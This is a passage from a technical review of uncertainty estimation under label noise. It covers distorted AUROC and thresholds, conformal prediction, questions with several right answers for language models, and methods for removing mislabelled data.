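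The same experiment ranked tiles by disagreement, measured as the variance between predictions, and by the confidence of the averaged prediction, for seven methods on three groups of slides. Variance never gave the better accuracy curve. For the plain ensemble on familiar clinics, the area under the curve was 0.914 with variance and 0.918 with confidence. The largest difference was for augmentation ensembles at one unfamiliar clinic, where the area was 0.861 with variance and 0.884 with confidence.

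## How wrong test labels distort measured separation and thresholds

Most of the experiments so far corrupted the training labels and tested on clean ones. If the test labels are wrong instead, the network and its uncertainty scores stay the same, but the measured AUROC can fall substantially because some correct predictions, most of them confident, now count as errors.

### How far the measured AUROC falls

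Suppose a classifier with ten classes makes 1,000 predictions, 90% of them correct, and its true AUROC is 0.90. Then 5% of the test labels are replaced at random, each with one of the other nine classes. Of the 900 correct predictions, 45 now count as wrong. Five of the 100 wrong predictions also get a wrong label, but each has only a one in nine chance of matching that label and counting as correct.

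| | Counted as correct | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 855 | 45 |
| Truly wrong | 0.6 | 99.4 |

About 144 predictions count as wrong, and 31% of them are in fact right. The group counted as correct is almost pure.

A result from Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, gives the effect on the AUROC. Let a be the share of the "wrong" group that is truly correct, and b the share of the "correct" group that is truly wrong. The AUROC compares one random prediction from each group, which gives four cases:

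| From the "wrong" group | From the "correct" group | Chance of this pair | Chance that the first is more uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong | Truly correct | (1 − a)(1 − b) | true AUROC |
| Truly correct | Truly correct | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| Truly wrong | Truly wrong | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| Truly correct | Truly wrong | ab | 1 − true AUROC |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

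measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

In the example, 1 − a − b is 0.688, so the measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.688 × 0.40, or 0.775. Even a perfect uncertainty score would have a measured AUROC of only 0.84. In the earlier illustration of flattening, the AUROC fell to 0.78 only when 40% of the training labels were wrong.

More accurate classifiers suffer more, because they make few real errors and the false ones soon outnumber them. These are the results for 5% uniform noise and ten classes:

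| True accuracy | Share of "wrong" group that is right | Measured AUROC if the true one is 0.90 | Measured AUROC of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 31% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 49% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 83% | 0.57 | 0.58 |

If a developer raised accuracy from 90% to 99% without changing the true AUROC, the measured AUROC would drop to little better than chance.

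The formula assumes that correct predictions counted as wrong because of label errors have the same distribution of uncertainty scores as other correct predictions, and that the same holds for wrong predictions counted as correct. Uniform noise meets this condition, but class-dependent noise may not, for example if annotators often mislabel cats and the network is also less confident about cats.

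When the assumption holds, a and b are the same for every uncertainty score applied to the same predictions, so the scores still rank correctly on a large enough test set. But the differences between their measured AUROCs shrink, so the order may be wrong on a small test set. Anyone who knows a and b can recover the true AUROC by dividing the measured excess over 0.5 by 1 − a − b, then adding 0.5. For the classifier that is 99% accurate, this means dividing by 0.17, which multiplies the sampling error by about six.

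*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for the measured AUROC when each "right" or "wrong" mark flips with probability p: (1 − 2p) × true AUROC + p. This agrees with the formula from Menon and colleagues only when a and b both equal p, which requires half of the predictions to be wrong. With 900 right predictions, 100 wrong ones and 5% of the marks flipped, the simpler formula gives 0.86, but the correct value is 0.77.

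### When label errors depend on the score

Label errors can also make the measured AUROC too high, and the clearest evidence comes from language models. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so researchers often use a program to compare each answer with a reference answer and mark it right or wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of marking answers, using four language models, four sets of questions and eight uncertainty scores.

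ROUGE-L, a widely used program, measures how much wording two texts share. In its usual form, it gives long answers low marks because the reference answers are short. One of the uncertainty scores multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so it also rates long answers as more uncertain. A long correct answer can therefore be marked wrong and rated highly uncertain, which counts as a detected error even though the answer was right.

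Suppose a test set has 500 short answers and 500 long ones, with 80% correct in each group. An uncertainty score that only measures length has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the program wrongly rejects a quarter of the correct long answers, 300 answers count as wrong, and 200 of them are long. Of the 700 that count as right, 300 are long. The measured AUROC rises to 0.62, though the score contains no information about errors.

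Santilli and colleagues found that answer length picked out wrong answers about as well as real uncertainty scores when programs marked the answers by shared wording or similar measures, but came last when another language model marked them. Marking by language model also agreed best with people, who judged 450 of the answers.

Their proof is slightly too strong. It concludes that the measured AUROC exceeds the true one whenever confident answers are more likely to be wrongly marked correct. The argument only shows that it exceeds the value in Menon and colleagues' formula, which is itself below the true AUROC. Whether the final number is too high or too low depends on which effect is larger. (A perfect score, for instance, can't be overstated.)

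The marking method can also change which uncertainty score looks best. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that perplexity, a common score, was among the top three on 12.5% of their tests when they averaged over several language-model markers, and on 44% when they chose the most favourable marking method. *MCQA-Eval* (2025) reports that language models differ in which answers they mark as correct, and that one model can give the same answer different marks. Adding simulated noise to the marks changed the ranking of the uncertainty scores.

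In tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues, averaging the AUROC over four markers roughly halved its random variation. Averaging can't remove the effect of mistakes that all the markers share, and because each marker's AUROC is pulled towards 0.5, the average is too.

The problem is more dangerous for image classifiers when the same annotators label the training and test sets. Suppose a network makes 100 errors. Eighty are more uncertain than 95% of correct predictions, on average, and the other 20 are as confident as correct predictions. The true AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.86. If those 20 are deer that the annotators call "horse" in both sets, the network's "horse" predictions count as correct, which hides the errors that a filter can't catch and raises the measured AUROC to 0.95.

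### Test data with exact probabilities

Simulated data can avoid wrong test labels. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) generates short memos about peer review, credit risk and leaks of confidential information. Each memo reveals only part of the hidden state that determines the outcome. Adding up the probabilities of all the hidden states that fit a memo gives the exact probability of each outcome.

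In the leak task, a simulated AI worker files reports under a random 16-letter identifier. Half the time, it replaces one letter, at a position that depends on the type of report, with a secret letter. In the hardest version, the secret letter is known only to lie in a range such as a to h. There was no leak if the letter at that position is outside the range, but if it is inside, the probability of a leak is 26/(26 + 8), or 76%, because an unaltered identifier has a letter from that range in that position 8 times in 26.

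These probabilities also show how much separation is possible. For an eight-letter range, the best classifier answers "leak" whenever the letter is inside the range, and it is right 85% of the time. All its errors have the same uncertainty as 59% of its correct answers and higher uncertainty than the other 41%, so no score can have an AUROC above 0.70. On ordinary test data, someone who saw 0.70 could not tell whether the score was poor, the labels were wrong or the task was this ambiguous.

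Dai and colleagues score each answer by its exact probability of being right, so the score doesn't depend on which label was drawn. Program-writing agents given access to the test labels could reach 100% accuracy on those labels, but their average accuracy measured against the exact probabilities was below the best possible. The researchers also applied a measure of calibration to the true probabilities, and its estimate was above zero at every sample size purely because of sampling error. The study's memos come from fixed templates, so methods that do well on them may do worse on real documents.

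### Thresholds set on noisy labels

A developer who wants a certain error rate usually finds the threshold by counting errors on held-out labelled data. Under uniform noise, a derivation by Penso for measured accuracy also gives the measured selective risk. If a share e of the labels is wrong and there are K classes, then

measured risk = e + [1 − eK/(K − 1)] × true risk

For ten classes and 5% noise, the measured risk is 0.05 + 0.944 × true risk, so it is about 5% even if every accepted answer is right. With a target of 2%, no threshold qualifies, except by luck on a handful of examples, and the system withholds every answer. With a target of 10%, the true risk is 5.3%, and the system withholds many answers that it could have given. A developer who knows the noise rate can correct for this by raising the target. For a true risk of 2%, the measured risk should be 6.9%.

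Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, ran this experiment with language models that judge which of two answers is better. Their method accepts a judgment if its uncertainty is below a threshold. On labelled examples, each accepted judgment that matches the label earns 0.1 points and each one that doesn't costs 0.9. The method uses the highest threshold that leaves at least one point, which keeps the expected risk within 10% if the labels are right. Badshah and colleagues flipped some of these labels at random and tested on the original ones. These are the results for one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on a set of human preferences called MT-Bench:

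| Labels flipped | True selective risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% | 50.6% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 46.7% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 13.7% |
| 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |

The formula fits the experiment well. With two classes and 5% label noise, it predicts that a measured risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 5.6%, and the experiment found true risks of 4.6% to 5.6% across four models and three datasets. At 10% noise, the wrong labels alone produce a measured risk of 10%, which is the entire target, and coverage was between 1% and 20%.

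Badshah and colleagues consider this the desirable way to fail, because the system withholds too much instead of exceeding its risk limit. That holds for random label flips, but if people and the model share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, the labels will match the model's mistakes. The measured risk will then be too low and the threshold too permissive.

Real label errors are not uniform. Romano (2023) cites an analysis of ten popular datasets in the slides *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*. It found that 3.4% of labels were wrong on average, and 6% in ImageNet. If 6% of the labels had been wrong at random, Geifman and El-Yaniv could not have met their 2% error target on ImageNet, yet their network met it while answering 26% of the images. Either wrong labels must be rarer among the images the network is most confident about, or the network must make many of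 the same mistakes as the labels. In the second case, the true error rate would be higher than the measured one.

Calibrating on noisy labels causes a related problem for fixed cut-offs, such as those from Chow's rule. Penso tested a network that was 91% accurate on seven kinds of skin lesion. With 20% uniform noise in the held-out labels, such a network appears 73% accurate and therefore overconfident, so temperature scaling lowers its confidence. In the test, this raised the calibration error from 1.7% to 16.5%. Correcting the measured accuracy for the noise brought the error down to 1.4%.

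This correction needs a good estimate of the noise. On chest X-rays with 5% noise, Penso got a calibration error of 4.3% with the true transition matrix, 12.9% with a matrix estimated during training, and 5.7% when ignoring the noise.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of a single answer, and guarantees that the set contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The literature calls this probability "coverage", but it is different from the share of inputs that a filter answers, so the term here is "hit rate". The usual method has three steps:

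1. For each held-out example, compute how badly its recorded class fits, for instance as one minus the probability that the network gives to that class.
2. Find the threshold that 90% of these scores do not exceed (with a small correction for the size of the held-out set).
3. For a new input, return every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

A system can use the sets as a filter by answering when a set contains only one class and passing the input to a person otherwise. But the guarantee is an average over all inputs, so the error rate among single-class answers can exceed 10%.

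The guarantee requires the held-out examples and the new ones to come from the same source. Noisy labels break this condition, because the guarantee then covers the label an annotator would have recorded rather than the true label. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) show in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, the paper behind Romano's slides, that the hit rate for true labels often stays above the target anyway. For uniform noise, they prove this for one common score, if the classifier ranks the classes in the right order.

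Romano's slides explain why with an example in which the true probabilities of the five leading classes are 50%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 2%. The first three add up to 90%. If a tenth of the labels are redrawn at random from ten classes, the probabilities flatten to 46%, 28%, 10%, 5.5% and 2.8%, and it takes all five to reach 90%. This larger set contains the true class 97% of the time. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, Einbinder and colleagues used one annotator's labels, about 5% of which differed from the majority label of some 50 annotators. The share of sets containing the majority label rose from 90% to about 93%.

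Wrong labels can make the sets too large to use. When Penso redrew 20% of the held-out ImageNet labels at random, the average set grew from 16.6 classes to 502.6, and the hit rate rose from 90% to 99.9%. The sets grew this much because sets that contain every unchanged label cover only 80% of the recorded labels. To reach 90%, they must also contain half of the random labels, which takes about half of the 1,000 classes. The sets also contained about half of all the classes in Penso's other experiments, which had 10, 100 or 200 classes.

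Penso's correction subtracts the random labels that a set contains by chance. On ImageNet, this reduced the average set to 20.9 classes with a hit rate of 91.9%, using a safety margin of 1.9 percentage points to account for the finite number of examples. Two earlier corrections needed margins of 18 and 47 points, which would raise a 90% target above 100%, so their sets had to contain every class. Penso's small margin applies only to uniform noise, and none of the margins is useful for a general transition matrix.

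Noise can also make the hit rate too low, if the recorded labels become easier to predict than the true ones. Einbinder and colleagues found this when they relabelled the rarest classes as the most common one, as might happen if annotators overlook a rare disease. Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on 900 scans. Another 100 scans all show disease, but the network gives "healthy" 0.6 and "diseased" 0.4. With correct labels and a 95% target, the threshold on one minus the probability has to rise to 0.6, so those 100 scans get both classes and go to a doctor. If annotators recorded 60 of them as healthy, a threshold of 0.4 already includes 96% of the recorded labels. All 100 scans then get the single answer "healthy", and the true hit rate is 90%.

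No conformal method can rule out a lower hit rate without some assumption about the noise or the score. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, for any label noise, some score function lowers the hit rate. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) gives an explicit factor for the change, which can be positive or negative. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) cites a convenient condition for safety, which is that true labels score below the chosen threshold at least as often as recorded labels do. Checking this condition requires some clean labels or a model of the noise.

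Other recent work finds the same trade-off between safety and usefulness. For predictions of numbers, *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) explains that noise which spreads out the labels preserves the guarantee but makes the intervals very wide. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies thresholds that change as new labels arrive. Uniform noise moves the hit rate away from its target, and the gap grows with the noise rate. A modified loss removes the gap if the noise rate is known. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) cleans the held-out labels first, which gave smaller prediction sets on CIFAR-10 photographs with human labels, using either 500 or 9,500 examples.

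A system can have a good hit rate and still fail to withhold wrong predictions. In *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025) trained a conformal method, which abstains when no class fits, on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 with some labels corrupted, then tested it on all ten digits. The average hit rate for the familiar digits almost never fell below its 95% target. But the first 10% of noise sharply reduced how often the method abstained on the digits 6 to 9, where any answer it gave was wrong.

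## Language models and questions with more than one answer

The classifiers in the earlier sections choose from a short list of classes, and each input has one true class. A language model writes its own answer, and many questions have several correct answers, so a correct answer can have high uncertainty even if every label in the data is correct.

### Uncertainty scores for generated text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose someone asks which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, and the model answers "insulin". There are four common ways to score the uncertainty of that answer:

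- Token probabilities: multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If "insulin" has two tokens with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.98, the answer has a probability of 0.40. Long answers multiply more numbers, so some scores average over the tokens instead.
- Agreement between samples: the model answers the question ten times, choosing its tokens partly at random. If seven answers mean insulin, two glucagon and one cortisol, three of the ten disagree with the original answer.
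- Semantic entropy: a second model groups the samples by meaning, and the score is the entropy across the groups. In its simplest form, shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.16 bits. If the seven insulin answers came in three wordings (four, two and one), treating each wording as a separate answer would give 2.12 bits.
- Stated confidence: the model reads its own answer and gives a probability that it is right, such as 0.9.

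Hybrid scores combine these, for example by multiplying a token-based score by the disagreement between samples.

### How several right answers resemble label noise

Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers to the question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" A model that has learned this well might give each a probability of about a third. Label noise has a similar effect on a classifier. In both cases, the training data spread the target over several values, so the model's highest probability falls.

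Unlike with label noise, all of these answers are correct. Withholding "heat" because its probability is only 0.33 loses a correct answer without preventing a mistake. Cleaning the data would not help, because there are no wrong labels to correct.

Uniform label noise flattens every prediction by the same formula, so it doesn't change how predictions rank by probability. Differences in the number of right answers between questions can reverse that ranking. If a question has ten equally good answers, a model may give each a probability of only 0.10, even though all ten are right. If a question has only one right answer, an answer with a probability of 0.50 may be wrong half the time. A filter on probability would withhold the ten right answers before this riskier one. Adding up the probabilities of all the right answers would solve this, but it requires already knowing which answers are right,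 which would make the filter unnecessary.

### One topic, three kinds of question

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested this with 539 triplets of questions. They started from questions with a list of right answers, and the language model GPT-5 rewrote each one in three ways, which human annotators then checked and corrected:

- The first version has one right answer. For example, one question names three European football competitions and asks which club was the first to win them all (Juventus).
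- The second accepts any answer on the list, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- The third is the first with a key detail removed. The football question now refers only to "those tournaments", and nobody can answer it without knowing which ones it means.

They tested five models and 16 uncertainty scores, and measured separation with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, they withheld answers from most to least uncertain and plotted the accuracy of the rest. The PRR compares the area under this curve with the areas for a random order and an ideal one:

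PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for ideal order − area for random order)

A random order has a PRR of 0, an ideal order has a PRR of 1, and an order worse than random has a negative PRR. Averaged over all coverages, the PRR would be 0.93 for classifier A in the earlier ten-prediction example and 0.41 for classifier B. Goloburda and colleagues stop the curve at 75% of answers withheld, because withholding more would be impractical.

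With one right answer, semantic entropy had an average PRR of 0.589. With several, it fell to 0.429. Stated confidence fell much further, from 0.611 to 0.262. The averages hide large differences between the models:

| Model | Wrong answers out of 539 (one right / several right) | PRR of semantic entropy (one / several) | PRR of stated confidence (one / several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169 / 128 | 0.611 / 0.640 | 0.427 / 0.201 |
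| Gemma-3-12B | 167 / 126 | 0.605 / 0.484 | 0.437 / 0.338 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 190 / 159 | 0.533 / 0.530 | 0.572 / 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 / 83 | 0.743 / 0.237 | 0.764 / 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 / 44 | 0.454 / 0.252 | 0.855 / 0.295 |

The last two models account for almost nine-tenths of the fall in semantic entropy's average. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy worked slightly better on questions with several right answers. Stated confidence became worse for all five models. The figures for GPT-4.1 are the least certain, because they could change considerably if a few errors were ranked differently.

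### Two opposite failures

When a question has several right answers, a language model is more uncertain about each one. If it divides its probability equally among N right answers, each gets 1/N. Repeated samples also disagree, because the model gives different right answers. The uncertainty scores of correct answers then overlap more with those of wrong answers, so the filter withholds more correct answers.

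Ambiguous questions can instead make uncertainty too low. A model asked when "that building" was constructed may pick one building and give its date every time. The samples agree and their probabilities are high, so the uncertainty is low and the filter accepts the answer. Gemma's uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on the questions it answered wrongly. When Goloburda and colleagues mixed the ambiguous questions with the single-answer ones, the average PRR of semantic entropy was 0.444. Stated confidence was the best of the 16 scores on this mixture for Qwen and Llama-3.3-70B, so some models' stated confidence may reflect that a question is incomplete even when they answer it.

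A looser threshold keeps more of the varied correct answers but also accepts more answers to ambiguous questions, so moving the threshold can't fix both problems.

The result for ambiguous questions depends partly on the test's rules. A response counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer, and models did this at most 3.5% of the time. But the prompt told them to provide only the answer, in one sentence, which discourages asking questions. They might ask more often in ordinary use.

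A model can also be consistently wrong about a clear question. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports many wrong answers that semantic entropy misses because the model repeats them almost word for word. Its method fine-tunes models to vary their wrong answers more, which makes these errors easier to detect.

### Why entropy loses its guarantee

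Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain the first failure mathematically. They compare the model's probabilities p with the true distribution of right answers, p\*, and measure the model's error by the distance between them:

error = sum over all answers k of p\*(k) × log₂ [p\*(k) / p(k)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it represents model uncertainty.

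If only one answer is right, p\* gives it a probability of 1, and the error is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to that answer. High entropy then guarantees a large error. For example, if no answer has a probability above 0.40, the right one can't either, so the error is at least 1.32 bits. Low entropy means one answer has nearly all the probability. That answer could be wrong, but a model with a low average error can't make many such mistakes. Entropy and error therefore tend to rise together.

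The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several right answers. A model that assigns a probability of one third each to heat, fuel and oxygen has an entropy of 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers, but almost no error if all three are right. If only one were right, the same probabilities would mean an error of 1.58 bits. A score computed from the probabilities alone is the same in both cases.

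Disagreement between models has the same weakness. Suppose one model always answers "heat", another "fuel" and a third "oxygen". They disagree as much as they can, but the average of their predictions matches the true distribution almost exactly.

These arguments concern what could happen, and entropy might still be informative on real questions. Tomov and colleagues therefore estimated p\* for 468 questions from MAQA, which Goloburda and colleagues also used, and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They based the estimates on how often each right answer appears in Wikipedia with the subject of the question. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. Other collections of text gave similar distributions.

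They then measured the chance that, of two questions, the one with the larger error also has the higher uncertainty score. As with the AUROC, 0.5 is random. These are the ranges across six models, with TriviaQA as the set of questions with one right answer:

| Uncertainty score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
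| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network reading the model's internal features | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the results as near-random on questions with several answers. That description fits the results on MAQA better than those on AmbigQA. On the most ambiguous questions, many uncertainty scores did worse than chance, meaning that higher uncertainty went with smaller error.

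The results also suggest why Goloburda and colleagues found the largest falls in the strongest models. From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, semantic entropy's score improved from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. A small model often can't produce any right answer and makes scattered guesses, so a wide spread still suggests error. A large model can produce more of the right answers, so more of its spread is variety among correct answers. If this pattern continues, the problem could be worse for today's leading models, which are much stronger than any in these two studies.

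However, Tomov and colleagues did not test how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that always answers "heat" is never wrong, so a filter should accept its answers, but by their measure it has an error of about 2.7 bits because it gives fuel and oxygen almost no probability. This matters in practice because the models trained to follow instructions gave only one answer to most questions, even those with several right answers. Goloburda and colleagues' result is more relevant to a filter because they marked each answer right or wrong. They found separation that was clearly weaker but still well above random.

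### Adding a signal for ambiguity

If uncertainty means something different on ambiguous questions, a system could estimate how ambiguous a question is and interpret the uncertainty accordingly. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tries two ways of doing this. The first trains one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, and weights them by the estimated chance that the question is ambiguous. The second uses a single predictor and adjusts its output by that chance.

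Their example is the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which has two accepted answers, 256 and 21 (the level after which the game gets no harder). The system predicted a 73.8% chance of error from semantic entropy alone, but almost no chance when it also used the ambiguity signal. The model's answer was right.

These are some of their PRRs for the model Qwen3-14B. The "estimated ambiguity" and "true labels" columns each show the better of the two methods:

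| Questions | Uncertainty score | No ambiguity signal | Estimated ambiguity | True ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA | All six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.761 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | All six scores | 0.787 | 0.813 | 0.788 |

With semantic entropy alone on AmbigQA, adding estimated ambiguity gave a gain of 0.09, while adding the true labels gave only 0.05. This is odd if the gain comes from knowing which questions are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that the estimate helps more because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The estimate may also add other evidence about errors, because the ambiguity predictor uses other uncertainty scores and the model's internal features. The much smaller gain when the error predictor already has all six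 scores supports this second explanation. The gain from ambiguity itself may therefore be closer to 0.05 than to 0.09.

The ambiguity estimates were also weak, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.73 for distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones. For both collections in the table, Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their training settings using the same questions they reported results on, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

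Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that a model's answers are a poor guide to whether a question is ambiguous. A model asked "Who won the championship in 2024?" may have information about only one championship and name its winner whichever one the question means, which hides the ambiguity. It may also give different answers to two wordings of the same question, which can make a clear question look ambiguous. Their method prompts a model to list possible readings of the question without answering it, groups the readings that have the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups.

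Across three benchmarks, this method detected ambiguous inputs with an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for methods based on answers, and generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens. The improvement in detection is small, and Nahum and colleagues did not test whether the method helps predict errors. It also leaves out clear questions with several right answers, such as the one about the fire triangle, because these have only one reading.

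### Fine-tuning on wrong labels

Developers often fine-tune a language model, or train it further on examples of a particular task. Wrong labels in those examples could make its uncertainty scores less reliable, as they do in image classifiers, but few studies have tested this directly.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three models to judge whether reviews were positive or negative after flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. At 40%, accuracy fell from 91% to 76% for GPT-2, from 94% to 58% for a small Qwen2 model and from 94% to 85% for Llama-2-7B. The study also examined changes inside the models, but it did not examine uncertainty. Khan and Misri's decision-encoder experiment measured confidence, but not how well it separated correct predictions from wrong ones.

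*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence, with and without random noise in the confidence values used for training. The AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.76 with noise and 0.77 without. The noise was small and affected only the confidence values, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of training on wrong answers.

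Two other studies corrupted the labels used to build a separate detector of false answers. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), wrong training labels made a fine-tuned detector worse. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), flipping up to half of the labels hardly changed the AUROC of an entropy-based score. That score depended little on labels, since a version that used none did almost as well.

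A direct test would be to replace a known share of the answers in the fine-tuning data with wrong ones, then measure the AUROC on questions whose reference answers are correct. Each of those questions should have only one right answer, because otherwise variation among right answers could be mistaken for damage from the wrong labels.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" based on factual questions. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, it is the share that the model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. According to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate in November was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

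These rates measure how readily a model answers when it doesn't know, but they don't measure separation. Suppose a model would get 600 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all. If it declines 90% of them at random, it gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. That leaves 940 questions it didn't answer correctly, so its rate is 40 in 940, or 4%, even though which questions it declined has nothing to do with which it would get wrong.

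If the same model answers every question, its rate is 100%, because it gives a wrong answer to all 400 questions it can't answer correctly. Yet its uncertainty scores might be higher for every wrong answer than for any right one, and a filter could then remove all the errors. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 1%.

A guessing rate is more informative alongside accuracy. If a model answers 60% of all questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 50%, it answers another 20% wrongly and declines the rest. Its coverage is therefore 80% and its selective risk is 25%. Together, these values give one point on the risk–coverage curve, at the threshold the model uses. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the newer model's accuracy rose by 8 points while its guessing rate fell from 60% to 54%. The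 newer model is better on both measures, but they don't show whether its uncertainty ranks errors any better. To find out, testers would need an answer and an uncertainty score for every question, including those the model would normally decline.

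## Methods that restore the separation

Early stopping, ensembles and logit normalisation can improve an uncertainty score even when no one knows which labels are wrong. Other methods deal with the noise more directly by removing wrong labels, undoing their average effect, making training less sensitive to them, or measuring how much each prediction depends on them. Most studies of these methods report only accuracy, which can improve even if the uncertainty score is no better at separating wrong predictions from correct ones.

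### Removing wrong labels

Confident learning is a widely used way to find mislabelled training examples. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, describe how it works:

1. Split the data into parts and predict each part with a network trained on the others, so that no network has memorised the labels it is checking.
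2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all examples with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an example labelled "dog" as a probable cat if its "cat" probability reaches the cat threshold. The counts give an estimate of how many cats have the label "dog".
4. Remove that many examples labelled "dog", starting with those whose "cat" probability exceeds their "dog" probability by the most.

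The thresholds adapt to flattened probabilities. With ten equally common classes, clear images and 40% uniform noise, no ideal "cat" probability exceeds 0.60, so none would pass a fixed cut-off of 0.8. Of the images labelled "cat", 60% are cats with a "cat" probability of 0.60, and 40% are something else with a probability of 0.044. The threshold is the average of these probabilities, 0.38. A cat labelled "dog" still has a "cat" probability of 0.60, well above the threshold.

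Jakubik and colleagues added Monte Carlo dropout and entropy to confident learning and found label errors more accurately on four image datasets. Networks trained without the flagged examples were also more accurate than networks trained on all the data. The label errors were synthetic, and they were class-dependent, as confident learning assumes.

The main risk is losing correct but unusual examples. *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cow in a desert. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass gives "cow" a low probability, so the training loss is high, just as it is for a camel labelled "cow". Oh and colleagues proved that, in a simplified two-class problem, examples with a high loss are mislabelled more often than average, but those with the highest entropy are not. A high loss with low entropy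 is therefore a better sign of a wrong label than a high loss alone. This stops working once a network starts to memorise, because its entropy on a mislabelled example rises as its prediction moves from the true class to the recorded one.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, instead track entropy throughout training. They compute an example's entropy after every epoch, count it as positive if the network predicts the recorded label and negative if it doesn't, and add up the results. A mislabelled example usually ends with a negative total, while a hard but correctly labelled one often starts negative and then turns positive. To set a threshold, they give some random examples the label of a made-up class and average their totals.

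The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that the method flags:

| Data | Signed entropy | Best other method | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 20% synthetic errors | 59% | 57% | 43% |
| Chest X-rays, real errors | 84% | 80% | 69% |
| CIFAR-100N, real errors | 81% | 79% | 68% |

Without the sign, entropy scored only 45% on the skin lesions. Even a score of 59% leaves many wrong labels in the data. If 2,000 of 10,000 images are mislabelled and the method flags 2,000, about 1,190 of the flagged images would be mislabelled and 810 correctly labelled. After removing them, about 10% of the remaining 8,000 images would still have wrong labels.

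The 810 lost images are probably harder than average, and losing hard images affects a filter more than it affects accuracy. For example, Dolezal and colleagues' networks learned uncertainty from in-between cancer slides with conflicting labels. A cleaning method might have removed many of those slides.

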